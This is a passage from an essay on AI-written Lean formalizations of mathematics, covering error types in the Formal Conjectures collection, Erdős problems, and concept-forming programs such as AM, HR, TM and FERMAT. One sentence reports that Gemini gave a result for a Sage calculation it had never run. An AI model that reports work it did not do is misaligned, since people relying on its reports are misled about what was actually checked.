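People can find a wrong formal statement by reading it, but they read slowly and miss mistakes. For *Beyond Compilation* (2026), reviewers compared AI-written Lean statements with the textbook originals, and a majority accepted at least three that Lean could show to be unfaithful. People can also give the statement to a strong AI prover and look closely at any surprising result.

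*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, opened by Google DeepMind in May 2025, that relies on this method. It holds 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved problems and 2,994 are supporting statements. Nearly half come from the problems of Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Each entry gives the original wording as a comment, followed by a Lean theorem, usually with `sorry` in place of a proof. Buzzard's best evidence that Axiom had stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly was that Axiom's system proved it, but an open problem has no proof to use as evidence.

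### Proving and disproving each statement

A contributor drafts a statement, now usually with AI tools, and a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to approve it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, also runs on new submissions. AlphaProof and other systems then regularly try to prove and disprove each statement in the collection. When a system succeeds on a supposedly open problem, a person inspects the result. Most often the statement turns out to be wrong, so someone rewrites it and the provers can try again. If the original wording was at fault, the project tells the source, and Bloom regularly adjusts his website as a result.

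AlphaProof searches for both a proof and a disproof of a statement. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025), this was first meant for the many olympiad problems that ask for an answer. A language model proposed about 100 candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved about 98 of them. Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, found the feature useful for catching his own mistakes. While formalizing results related to the prime number theorem, he wrote intermediate claims for AlphaProof to prove, and it disproved "embarrassingly many" of them. He could usually see quickly which assumption he had left out.

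A disproof is more informative than a failed proof. When OProver's first attempt at the Putnam problem failed, the statement was true and the proof was at fault. A disproof establishes that the statement is false as written, though somebody still has to work out why. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes an agent that added hypotheses while formalizing a paper. When asked to remove them, the agent got stuck and eventually returned a counterexample. The counterexample was logically sound, but it depended on corner cases of "rounding to odd" that that paper's definition did not settle and that the agent had filled in wrongly.

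A disproof of a claim already known to be false can still be misleading, because the formal statement may be false for a different reason. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes formalizing the refutation of Erdős Problem 56, for which Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian had found a counterexample in 1994 with a parameter equal to 212. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial counterexample with parameters like 2, because the formal statement lacked a hypothesis that the source had left somewhat implicit. A system that recorded only "false" would have missed this error.

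### What goes wrong

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three kinds, by where the error arises. In translation-level errors, the original text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it. In underspecification errors, the text is accurate but omits details that readers are expected to know. In source-level errors, the text does not say what its author intended. The project has corrected 291 misformalizations.

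| Level | Type | Typical fault | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | A misplaced bracket changes how Lean reads a formula | 9 (3.1%) |
| Translation | Semantic | Lean's objects or operations behave unexpectedly | 103 (35.4%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | A hypothesis is missing or a quantifier is wrong | 140 (48.1%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source assumes a condition without stating it | 23 (7.9%) |
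| Source | Reporting | The wording changed as people repeated it | 15 (5.2%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine error | 1 (0.3%) |

So about 87% of the corrections were to the translation. Some semantic errors resemble the wedged numbers example. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, which are 0 beyond its degree. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. In another case, a formalizer used Mathlib's `Partition` for a group divided into subgroups. For subgroups, `Partition` requires only that the parts together generate the group, not that every element lies in one of them. In the group with elements 0, a, b and a + b, where adding any element to itself gives 0, the subgroups {0, a} and {0, b} generate the whole group, but neither contains a + b.

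The number theorist Ben Green asked whether two sets of whole numbers up to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, must contain a pair of numbers, one from each set, whose sum is composite. The answer is no for N = 1, because both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green obviously meant large N, and the Lean version now includes this condition.

The one mathematical error was in Erdős Problem 728. As originally stated, the problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b is larger than n + C log n. If ε is less than 1, a = b = n is a solution for large n, because both products then equal n!·n!. The corrected version excludes this solution by considering only small ε and adding an upper limit on a + b of the form n + C′ log n.

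Problems that ask for a value can also go wrong when the answer only restates the question. If a problem asks which integers have some property, a prover could answer "the integers with that property", and Lean would accept the proof. The collection keeps the answer separate from the proof so that a person can judge whether it actually answers the question.

### Tests and an audit

Contributors are supposed to test any new definition by proving simple facts about it. The collection has 2,144 tests and 608 supporting lemmas for definitions. Together they make up 36.4% of its statements, and about 98% of them have formal proofs.

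The first Lean definition of polynomial growth contained a mistake that a good test would have caught. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable within n steps, using a finite set of generators, is at most C·n^d for every n ≥ 1, where C and d are constants. Pairs of integers under addition are a standard example, since 2n² + 2n + 1 pairs are reachable within n steps of one unit up, down, left or right. The Lean definition required the bound at n = 0 too. One element is reachable in zero steps, but C·0^d is 0 for positive d, and d = 0 allows only a bounded number of elements. The pairs of integers therefore didn't qualify. Testing the definition on this group would have exposed the mistake, but the one-element group would have passed.

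The project also audited 100 statements that it uses to compare AI systems. It had drawn them at random from everything except the open problems, and 43 of them were tests or supporting lemmas. The audit found 14 unfaithful statements, which is a lower bound:

- seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals;
- four could not be proved as stated;
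- three were weaker than the intended claim, and at most two of these had a trivial proof.

*Formal Conjectures* concludes that the errors barely affect the comparison of AI systems. That seems right, but a mathematician who wanted to cite one of these theorems would care about all 14 errors. The audit also suggests that a prover can miss such errors. AlphaProof, run ten times on the set with each of two search budgets, disproved none of the 100 statements, although four were unprovable. The seven statements with small shifts in meaning are even harder to catch this way, because a proof of one would look like a normal success.

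### Erdős Problem 124

One case of Problem 124 is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a + b + c, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, b in base 4 and c in base 7. This means that a is a sum of different powers of 3, b of 4 and c of 7. For example, 100 = (81 + 3) + 16 + 0. The full problem covers any set of different bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

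In November 2025 Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean statement, and Aristotle proved it overnight. The statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis. A proof that relied on it would have established a weaker result than the problem required, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the hypothesis could be removed.

But the problem itself was easy. The powers of all the bases can be listed in order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. For any number x in the list and each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the bases shows that the numbers before x in the list add up to at least x − 1. If those numbers can produce every total up to their sum, then including x leaves no gap, so every positive whole number can be reached. This principle is known as Brown's criterion.

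Erdős had published the problem in this form in 1997. A year earlier, he and Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li had published a harder version, which allows only the powers from dᵏ upwards, for a fixed k of at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the same estimate guarantees a sum of only x − 4, so the argument fails. The harder version also requires the bases to have no common factor, because otherwise every total would be a multiple of that factor. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

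It is uncertain whether Erdős omitted it by mistake. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Lean Zulip, Bloom raised the possibility that Erdős knew the easy argument and miswrote the problem. He called this pure speculation, and thought it strange in that case that the 1996 paper didn't mention the argument. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle with the easier one. Deleting the extra hypothesis was a plain correction, but someone also had to decide which question Erdős was asking.

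### Erdős Problem 978

Repeated attempts to formalize Problem 978 in Lean changed the informal question. A number is m-th-power-free if no m-th power greater than 1 divides it; square-free numbers are the case m = 2. Let f be a polynomial of degree k with integer coefficients that is irreducible, meaning it doesn't factor into polynomials of lower degree with integer coefficients. The second part of the problem asked whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

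An early Lean version covered polynomials f of every degree k above 2. For k = 3, the question becomes whether f(n) has no divisor greater than 1 for infinitely many integers n. Only the values 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic takes each value at most three times, so the answer is trivially no. The correct condition is k > 3.

Another trivial obstacle is a power that divides every value. Consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

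The polynomial f is irreducible and has degree 5. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 8, so f(n) is too. Since 8 = 2³ and k − 2 = 3, f(n) is never cube-free. To avoid this, the question needs the assumption that for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

Specialists have long known that this condition is necessary. Hooley's *On the power free values of polynomials* (1967) called the corresponding assumption for (k − 1)-th powers the "obvious necessary condition", and Heath-Brown's *Powerfree Values of Polynomials* (2011) called such conditions "obviously necessary". The wording on Bloom's site left the condition out.

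People did not get the repair right at first. Erdős had proved in 1953 that f(n) is (k − 1)-power-free infinitely often, except possibly when k is a power of two, because 2^(k−1) may then divide every value. The Lean version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* excludes powers of two from the (k − 2) question as well, and adds the condition on primes with the exponent k − 1. The polynomial above meets all the hypotheses, since its degree is not a power of two and f(0) = 8 is not divisible by the fourth power of any prime. But f(n) is never cube-free, so this version is false.

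*Formal Conjectures* has the correct exponent, k − 2, but still excludes degrees that are powers of two. This exclusion is no longer needed, and it rules out n⁴ + 2, the only specific polynomial in the original problem. (The Lean file includes n⁴ + 2 as a separate question.) In Lakatos's terms, excluding those degrees is exception-barring, while the condition on primes resembles lemma-incorporation because it comes from the reason for the failure.

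### Correcting a statement and revising a definition

These corrections changed the hypotheses of the questions but left the meanings of terms such as "power-free" and "irreducible" unchanged. Such corrections can be checked against a standard outside the Lean code, either the original text or an assumption that specialists already made. When a definition is revised, there is no such standard, because what mathematicians want the term to mean is changing.

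The loop would treat both cases alike. Suppose the collection had contained Euler's formula for polyhedra with Legendre's definition, and a prover had found the picture frame, for which V − E + F is 0 instead of 2. A reviewer would probably have concluded that the formalizer forgot a hypothesis and limited the theorem to convex polyhedra. That correction would have been reasonable, but it would have discarded the example that leads to the genus. The classification of errors has no category for a statement that was as intended but showed that a different concept would be better.

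Even ordinary corrections take some judgement. Joseph Myers noted in the same Lean Zulip discussion that if a problem's literal statement is much easier than intended, one can reformulate it to keep the intended idea and rule out the easy argument. The new limit in Problem 728 does this. But a prover can find the easy argument without any information about the intended idea. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of many problems that Erdős had stated ambiguously.

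### How much people have to read

A reader can check the Lean version of Problem 978 by reading a few lines, because Mathlib already defines polynomials and irreducibility. But the classification of finite simple groups has roughly 5,600 lines of definitions, which are part of a much larger body of AI-generated code. Xena reports that the file with Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which does not yet define notions such as the cycle class map.

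Readers sometimes find that the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard estimates that this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated these main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the files before some of the formalizations were complete.

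One safeguard is to use a statement that someone else wrote before the proof existed. For its Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI took the statement from Google DeepMind's collection and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. Formal proofs of two other major results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, also used existing statements. This prevents anyone from tailoring a statement to fit the proof, but the statement could still be wrong.

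AI systems can do some of the checking, but not yet reliably. *ProofVMM* (2026) surveys tools such as claimcheck, which translates the Lean code back into ordinary language to detect drift from the original, and Lean Atlas, which organizes human review around the dependencies between definitions. In *Beyond Compilation*, a two-stage review that began with Claude Opus 5.5 missed about one in six human-confirmed errors. Google DeepMind published AI formalizations of thousands of research papers in December 2026, and the notice on its *Formal Papers* warns that the faithfulness of the statements is experimental and needs human verification.

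Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in a precise sense, than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking that a particular statement is right, and most of the 291 corrected errors did not involve ambiguity.

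### Do wrong definitions matter?

Christian Szegedy, an early advocate of automatic formalization who led the development of an AI agent called Gauss, thinks this checking is largely unnecessary. Kontorovich recalls Szegedy telling him, "It doesn't matter if the formalized statements and definitions are wrong!" Szegedy argues that mathematics is robust, since mathematicians have often stated things slightly wrongly and corrected them later, as with the Poincaré conjecture and Gauss's class number one problem. The definition of an open set also changed, from intervals on the real line to sets in any space with distances, and finally to Hausdorff's definition, which doesn't use distances. Szegedy expects people to find and fix the mistakes in wrong formal statements that are useful, and thinks the rest do no harm because nobody builds on them. He concludes that mathematicians don't need to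 learn Lean.

Kontorovich gives an example that seems at first to support Szegedy. The Archimedean property is that for every positive number ε there is a positive whole number N with 1/N < ε. In Lean, every function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. If the formal statement omits the condition that N is positive, N = 0 works for every ε and the theorem is worthless. Anyone who later tried to use it to prove that 1/n tends to 0 would get stuck, because 1/n ≤ 1/N can fail when N = 0. They would then find the missing condition.

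Kontorovich nevertheless says that he "cannot endorse" Szegedy's view, and holds himself responsible for every formal statement he uses, whoever translated it. His more worrying example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. The function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one. If that value had been 0, the usual statement of the hypothesis would have been false in Lean for a silly reason, and an AI system might have announced a disproof too long for anyone to read. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function, worked out that the value is not 0.

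Kontorovich also mentions that Gemini once gave a result for a calculation in the program Sage that it had never run. This is a good reason for people to run checks themselves, but it has little to do with definitions.

Szegedy's argument works best for statements in the middle of a library. The Archimedean mistake is found because another formal proof needs the theorem. Usually no other proof uses a project's final theorem, but a mistake in it can still do harm, because people read its name or a press release and rely on what they take it to mean. Guu's IsPrime, which leaves out 2 and 3, could mislead such readers indefinitely, because nothing they do with the theorem would cause an error in Lean.

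DeMillo and Lipton agree with Szegedy that mathematics corrects itself through use, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In their view, a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read, criticized and generalized it, which takes scarce human attention. They argue that there will not be enough of it for 722 manuscripts released at once. The Formal Conjectures project offers a partial answer, since AI provers have found many errors there without a person first having to use the statements. But the provers search for proofs and disproofs, and the audit's seven small shifts in meaning show that a wrong statement can still look like a good problem.

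## Which programs have formed or repaired mathematical concepts?

In the Formal Conjectures project, provers find the counterexamples and people decide what to change. Since the 1970s, a few researchers have written programs that also do part of the work of deciding what to change. They make new definitions, score them and sometimes use them to repair a false claim.

### AM and its critics

Lenat's *AM* (1976) describes a program of the same name that treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by rules of thumb. The program started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 rules in AM. Each definition was a short LISP program, and each concept had a number for its estimated worth. AM kept a queue of tasks, such as "find examples" or "generalise this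 definition", and worked first on those its rules gave the best reasons for.

AM reached the whole numbers by weakening a definition. It began by treating two lists as equal if their first elements were equal and the rest of the lists were equal. Random pairs of lists rarely passed this test, which triggered a rule for loosening definitions, and AM dropped the condition on the first elements. Any two lists of the same length pass the looser test, and AM got numbers from lengths. After it had multiplication and divisors, a rule that favoured extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes, and those with three are the squares of primes. AM later conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. Its only evidence was examples, because it had no prover.

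Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in *AM* that the behaviour Lenat reported did not match the method he described, and that the techniques behind the program's impressive performance were unclear. Lenat conceded some sloppiness in the write-up but defended the work. Ritchie (1991) noted in *Learning from am* that very little later research had built on the apparent breakthrough, although Lenat himself wrote a successor, EURISKO.

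Lenat and John Seely Brown later suggested that LISP's basic operations are so close to elementary mathematics that a small change to a short LISP definition often gives another meaningful one. If so, much of AM's success came from the language in which Lenat wrote the definitions, and a program that starts from a less convenient language should do worse.

### HR

Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, replaced AM's many rules of thumb with 15 general production rules that build new concepts from old ones. These include adding "there exists", negating a condition, setting two variables equal and combining two concepts. HR starts from a few background concepts and some example objects, and works out which objects satisfy each new definition.

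HR's best-known concept in number theory is the refactorable numbers, those divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. HR also produced the conjecture that every odd refactorable number is a square. This is easy to prove, because the number of divisors must be odd to divide an odd number, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990.

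HR forms conjectures by comparing concepts' lists of examples. If two concepts have the same examples, it conjectures that they are equivalent. If the examples of one all belong to the other, it conjectures an implication, and if it has found no examples of a concept, it conjectures that none exist. It would therefore have conjectured that there are no wedged numbers, whereas Lean accepted their definition without a warning. HR then passes each conjecture to a prover, usually Otter, and to Mace, a program that searches for finite counterexamples. The proofs and counterexamples establish what is true about a concept, but HR uses separate scores to decide which concepts to develop.

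### Pease's arguing agents

In doctoral work completed at Edinburgh in 2007, Alison Pease used copies of HR to model the classroom in Lakatos's dialogue. Several student agents each run HR on different examples, and a teacher agent manages the discussion. A student sends in a conjecture that fits all the objects it has, and the others look for counterexamples among theirs.

Suppose one student has the numbers 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. All of these have an even number of divisors, so it conjectures that every number does. Another student, which also has 4 and 9, replies that these have three divisors each. The first student can give up the conjecture or look for a concept that covers the counterexamples and none of the supporting cases. "Square" is such a concept, and the repaired conjecture, that every non-square has an even number of divisors, is true. If there is only one counterexample and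 no concept to cover it, the student can exclude it by name, as in "every even number except 2 is the sum of two primes".

Pease also modelled monster-barring. An agent counts how many of its conjectures a counterexample refutes. If the share exceeds a set threshold, the agent proposes excluding the object, and the agents vote. Zero is a good candidate for exclusion because every number divides it, so it refutes the claims that a number has finitely many divisors and that no divisor is larger than the number itself.

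The vote changes what a term already in use covers, which none of the programs above does. But the test behind it is questionable. The picture frame would refute Euler's formula and every conjecture that depends on it, including E = 3V − 6 for solids made of triangles, so agents that knew mostly ordinary solids would probably vote the frame out. Jonquières did much the same, and excluding the frame would have kept the agents from finding the genus. An object that refutes many conjectures may be irrelevant or may be the most important object in the discussion, and counting refutations doesn't show which.

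### TM

TM, the Theorem Modifier, puts a prover in charge of the result. Its creators describe it in Colton and Pease's *The TM system for repairing non-theorems*, which appeared in *Workshop on Disproving*, edited by Ahrendt, Baumgartner and de Nivelle (2004). The input is a set of axioms, such as those for groups, and a conjecture that may be false. TM then works as follows:

1. Otter tries to prove the conjecture, then its negation. It also tries to prove that the conjecture holds only for structures with a single element, or only for the others.
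2. If all this fails, Mace looks for structures with one to eight elements that satisfy the axioms, some for which the conjecture is true and some for which it is false.
3. HR forms concepts from these examples, usually for 1,000 to 5,000 steps.
4. TM picks out each concept whose examples all satisfy the conjecture, and adds it to the axioms as an extra condition.
5. Otter tries to prove each modified conjecture, and TM reports only those that it proves.

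One example is the false conjecture that all groups are commutative, meaning that ab = ba for any two elements. Mace finds a commutative group of every size from 1 to 8, and non-commutative ones of sizes 6 and 8. HR forms 37 narrower kinds of group in 5,000 steps. One consists of the groups in which every element is its own inverse, and Otter proves that these are all commutative. The inverse of ab is always b⁻¹a⁻¹, which equals ba in these groups. Since ab is also its own inverse, ab = ba.

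The last step is essential, because a concept can separate all the examples correctly and still give a false conjecture. Every group with an odd number of elements up to 8 is commutative, so "groups of odd size" would fit Mace's examples, but there is a non-commutative group with 21 elements. Otter could not prove the modified conjecture, so TM would not report it.

TM also guards against Baltzer's trick of writing the conclusion into the definition. If Otter can show that the new condition alone implies the conclusion, or is equivalent to it, TM lists the result separately with a warning. One flagged result was that commutative groups in which every element squares to the identity are commutative. The warning isn't always deserved, though. Another flagged result was that one can cancel on the left in any operation for which x(xy) = y, since multiplying both sides of ab = ac on the left by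 a gives b = c. That condition doesn't look like a restatement of the conclusion.

Colton and Pease tested TM on 98 false conjectures. Nine came from a standard library of problems for theorem provers, and they made the rest by damaging true theorems, for example by deleting an axiom. In the longest of three runs, TM found modifications they count as valid for 81 of the 98, or 83%. That figure is generous, because in 24 cases the modification is only that the conjecture holds for structures with one element and no others. Another 18 came with a warning, though Colton and Pease judged them valid on inspection. In the remaining 39, or 40% of the 98, TM formed a concept and proved a modified theorem without any caveat.

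One of the nine library problems is the conjecture that in every ring, w²xw² = 0 for all w and x. Mace found seven rings where this holds and six where it fails. HR formed one useful concept, the rings in which x·x = x + x for every x, and Otter proved the conjecture for those. Colton and Pease liked the symmetry of the condition. But if such a ring has an element 1 that leaves others unchanged under multiplication, then 1 = 1·1 = 1 + 1, so 1 = 0 and the ring has only one element. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the rings people meet first, such as the integers. It does apply to some larger rings, such as the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 with arithmetic modulo 8, but no one seems to have needed a name for this class. TM certified that the repair was correct but could not test whether anyone would want it.

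TM's repairs are exception-barring in Lakatos's sense. HR finds them by sorting examples, and the only information TM uses from the failed proof is that it failed. Colton and Pease wrote that they were also working on lemma-incorporation.

### Definitions made to order

A program can also ensure a supply of theorems by inventing the objects they are about. Cavallo, Dixon and Johansson, in *The theory behind TheoryMine*, describe a company that sold new theorems, which buyers could name. One program generated new recursive data types and functions on them, another generated statements about these, and others worked on the proofs. People only handled the orders. The theorems were new and proved, but the definitions were invented to provide something new to prove.

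### Scoring what is interesting

HR can form far more concepts than it can develop, so it needs numbers to choose between them. Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt five of its measures for FERMAT, a modern system in the same tradition:

- novelty compares a concept's list of examples with those of the other concepts;
- parsimony is 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs;
- productivity is the share of other concepts that the program has built directly from this one;
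- applicability is the share of known cases that satisfy the definition;
- comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept.

These measures are easy to compute, but they can easily rank trivial concepts above important ones. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, half are even and a quarter are prime, so "even" scores higher than "prime" on applicability. It also takes fewer steps to construct, and the two tie on parsimony. A condition that every number satisfies, such as n = n, scores higher than both on applicability. Productivity could favour the primes, but only after the program had started building on them. The novelty formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print is the share of concepts with the same examples, so less novel concepts score higher. If their code follows the formula as printed, that may be why novelty did hardly better than random choice.

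FERMAT's nine rules for definitions resemble HR's. They can define the primes starting with the successor function, which adds 1. Repeating it gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. Then x divides y if there is a z with y = x × z, and the primes are the numbers with exactly two divisors. Four further rules produce conjectures, which FERMAT sends to Z3, an automatic prover.

Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted FERMAT to learn its own measure of interestingness. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes small Python programs that score concepts. FERMAT explores with each program as its guide for up to a minute and gets a point for every item it reaches on a list of 180 concepts and statements from a number theory textbook. The language model then sees the best programs and writes variations on them. Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT reached 4.4 items on average with random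 choice, 5.9 with an equal mixture of HR's measures and 8.6 with comprehensibility. With the best learned measures it reached about 24, only 13% of the list.

The search tuned the measures on the same list that was then used to score them, so the result doesn't show that they would work in another subject. Some of the learned measures also rated "equals" far too highly, and the program filled up with redundant statements about equality. When it did find the primes, it had usually accumulated so much else that it could do little with them. More fundamentally, giving a point for each textbook item rewards rediscovery, so a concept better than anything in the textbook would score 0.

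### Human choices and model judges

Others let a language model judge what is interesting. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested such judges and some simple measures against choices mathematicians had made, such as the main results listed in Mathlib's files and curated lists of famous theorems. A score of 0.5 means that a method ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one half the time, as chance would, and 1 means that it always does.

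The ratio of proof length to statement length, a popular measure, scored 0.69 for the main results in Mathlib's files. It has counterexamples, since a routine calculation can be very long and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. A weighted combination of features scored 0.78, using only features available once the theorem has a proof. A language model that saw only the statement scored 0.76, and combining the two scored 0.81.

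Main definitions were much harder to identify. Mathlib's files mark 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main. Predictions from features of the definition itself scored 0.61 and the language model scored 0.55, barely better than chance. Predictions from how much later work used the definition scored 0.68, but a program that has just formed a concept doesn't have that information. Later use did not improve predictions for theorems. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible, and suggests that an exploring program could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. That fits the history of condensed sets, which went unnamed for years after they were first defined.

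The judges were open models from 2024, and a stronger one might do better. Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants of selected theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. With the trivial variants removed, the judge picked the original in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. TM leaves its users to make this kind of choice among similar theorems, since it produced an average of about three modified theorems per conjecture in its longest run.

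### Conjectures that keep their subject

MECA (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to turn vague research directions into precise conjectures, and it revises statements much more freely than TM. Explorer agents propose a conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it, called mechanisms. Each mechanism records what it requires, what it establishes and what gap remains. Critic agents check the arguments, and a judge decides whether they make real progress but still leave something open.

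In one example, a method for minimising a function computes its next point in two ways, using two slightly different notions of distance. If the curvature of the first is at least μ, and the two curvatures differ by at most ε, then the two new points are no further apart than ε/μ times the length of the second step. The argument works only if both new points stay inside the region where the curvature bounds hold. MECA records that condition as a gap, which another mechanism may fill, perhaps by showing that small enough steps never leave the region. This is closer to lemma-incorporation than anything in TM, because the condition comes from the argument. But Long and colleagues stress that the critics' approval is not a formal proof. Their test set of 100 semi-open problems remained challenging for the automated provers they tried.

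MECA's agents can revise a conjecture, but not its central object, the assumptions they may use or the list of forbidden simplifications. Long and colleagues worry that a statement will become trivial if it adapts too freely to the available arguments. The worry is reasonable, and Baltzer's polyhedra are a good example of the problem. But MECA's rule would also have prevented the move from polyhedra to surfaces with handles, because that changed the central object.

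Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, use Lean in nearly the opposite way to TM. Their system keeps a conjecture if Lean can parse and type-check it and two automatic tactics fail to prove it. The tactic `exact?` looks for a library result that settles the statement at once, and `aesop` tries general proof steps. All 20 candidates passed, so the filter gives little evidence about their quality. False statements also pass it easily. For example, Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it allows zeros, but it type-checks and no sound tactic can prove it.

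### When proof decides the fate of a concept

HR, TM, TheoryMine and FERMAT all use formal or automatic proof. HR and FERMAT use it to settle statements, and they can keep a definition even if nothing has been proved about it. TM is the exception, because it gives the user a new concept only if that concept makes a particular theorem provable. The concept therefore has a purpose, which most definitions in FERMAT lack, but the purpose is only as good as the conjecture TM started from.

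These four add new concepts without changing definitions already in use. TM, for example, does not change the definition of "group". Pease's agents can change what a term covers, but they do it by voting. *Automating the Repair of Faulty Logical Theories* (Li, 2022) goes further by combining abduction, which adds missing assumptions, with belief revision, which removes or weakens rules, and conceptual change, which alters the vocabulary.

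Suppose a theory contains the rule that every polyhedron has V − E + F = 2 and the fact that the frame is a polyhedron, but a person has marked "the frame has V − E + F = 2" as false. Belief revision could restrict the rule or drop the fact. Conceptual change could split "polyhedron" into two terms, with the rule applying to one and the frame falling under the other. All of these changes remove the wrong conclusion, so logic alone does not determine which to use. The theories are also simple, similar to the database language Datalog, which is far too weak for most mathematics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) still lists as unresolved how a machine can transform its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

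## Does proof feedback help a system find a new concept?

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured what proof adds to concept formation by running the same system with and without a prover's verdicts. Their benchmark comes from the history of Euler's formula. A program gets data about surfaces and a little linear algebra, and has to connect V − E + F with the Betti numbers without being given either concept. They released the paper in March, and a November version adds a comparison with language models.

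An old concept makes a convenient test because there is no agreed way to recognise a good new one. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which describes a test of AI systems on problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, acknowledges that there are no concrete proposals yet for measuring whether AI can produce useful definitions.

Michael Harris, an arithmetic geometer, had already proposed almost the same test in a January 2024 essay, reposted as PicoBlog's *Is AlphaGeometry a dead end?* He was responding to AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved olympiad geometry problems at the level of a gold medallist. Its training started from a billion random diagrams, but its developers had also built in a table of standard constructions, which Harris considered cheating. He proposed giving a successor only the axioms of Euclidean geometry and letting it generate its own constructions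 for as long as it took. If it rediscovered the Euler characteristic (the number V − E + F) without prompting, from statistical correlations alone, he would "begin to be impressed". If it also found the concept of a hole, he would be more than mildly impressed, and otherwise he would call the project a dud. Aggarwal and colleagues found the essay only while writing up their results.

### What the program starts with

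The data are closed surfaces made of triangles. The simplest dataset contains only spheres and tori (ring-shaped surfaces like that of the picture frame). Each surface has two matrices. The first has a row for every vertex and a column for every edge, and its entries mark which vertices each edge joins. The second has a row for every edge and a column for every triangle, and its entries mark which edges bound each triangle.

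The program that writes conjectures sees only four numbers for each matrix: its height, its width, its rank (the number of independent columns) and its nullity (the width minus the rank). These are two surfaces from the dataset:

| Quantity | Sphere | Torus |
|---|---|---|
| V (height of the first matrix) | 315 | 313 |
| E (width of the first, height of the second) | 939 | 939 |
| F (width of the second matrix) | 626 | 626 |
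| Rank of the first matrix, r₁ | 314 | 312 |
| Nullity of the first matrix, n₁ | 625 | 627 |
| Rank of the second matrix, r₂ | 625 | 625 |
| Nullity of the second matrix, n₂ | 1 | 1 |
| V − E + F | 2 | 0 |
| n₁ − r₂ | 0 | 2 |

The program has to form the last two rows itself. But the Betti number b₁ takes only one subtraction, n₁ − r₂, where n₁ is the number of independent loops of edges and r₂ is the number of independent outlines of faces. The other two Betti numbers are b₀ = V − r₁ and b₂ = n₂. By the rank–nullity theorem, E = r₁ + n₁ and F = r₂ + n₂, and substituting these turns V − E + F into b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

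Most of the historical difficulty was seeing that linear algebra could be used to study the shape of a solid, and anyone given these eight numbers skips that step. Aggarwal and colleagues accept that the step was a breakthrough and "perhaps hard to entirely control for". They argue that matrices are the most natural way to present polyhedra today, and that they processed the matrices only with standard functions. They add that the system's only way to learn that the numbers describe linear maps is a yes-or-no verdict from a prover.

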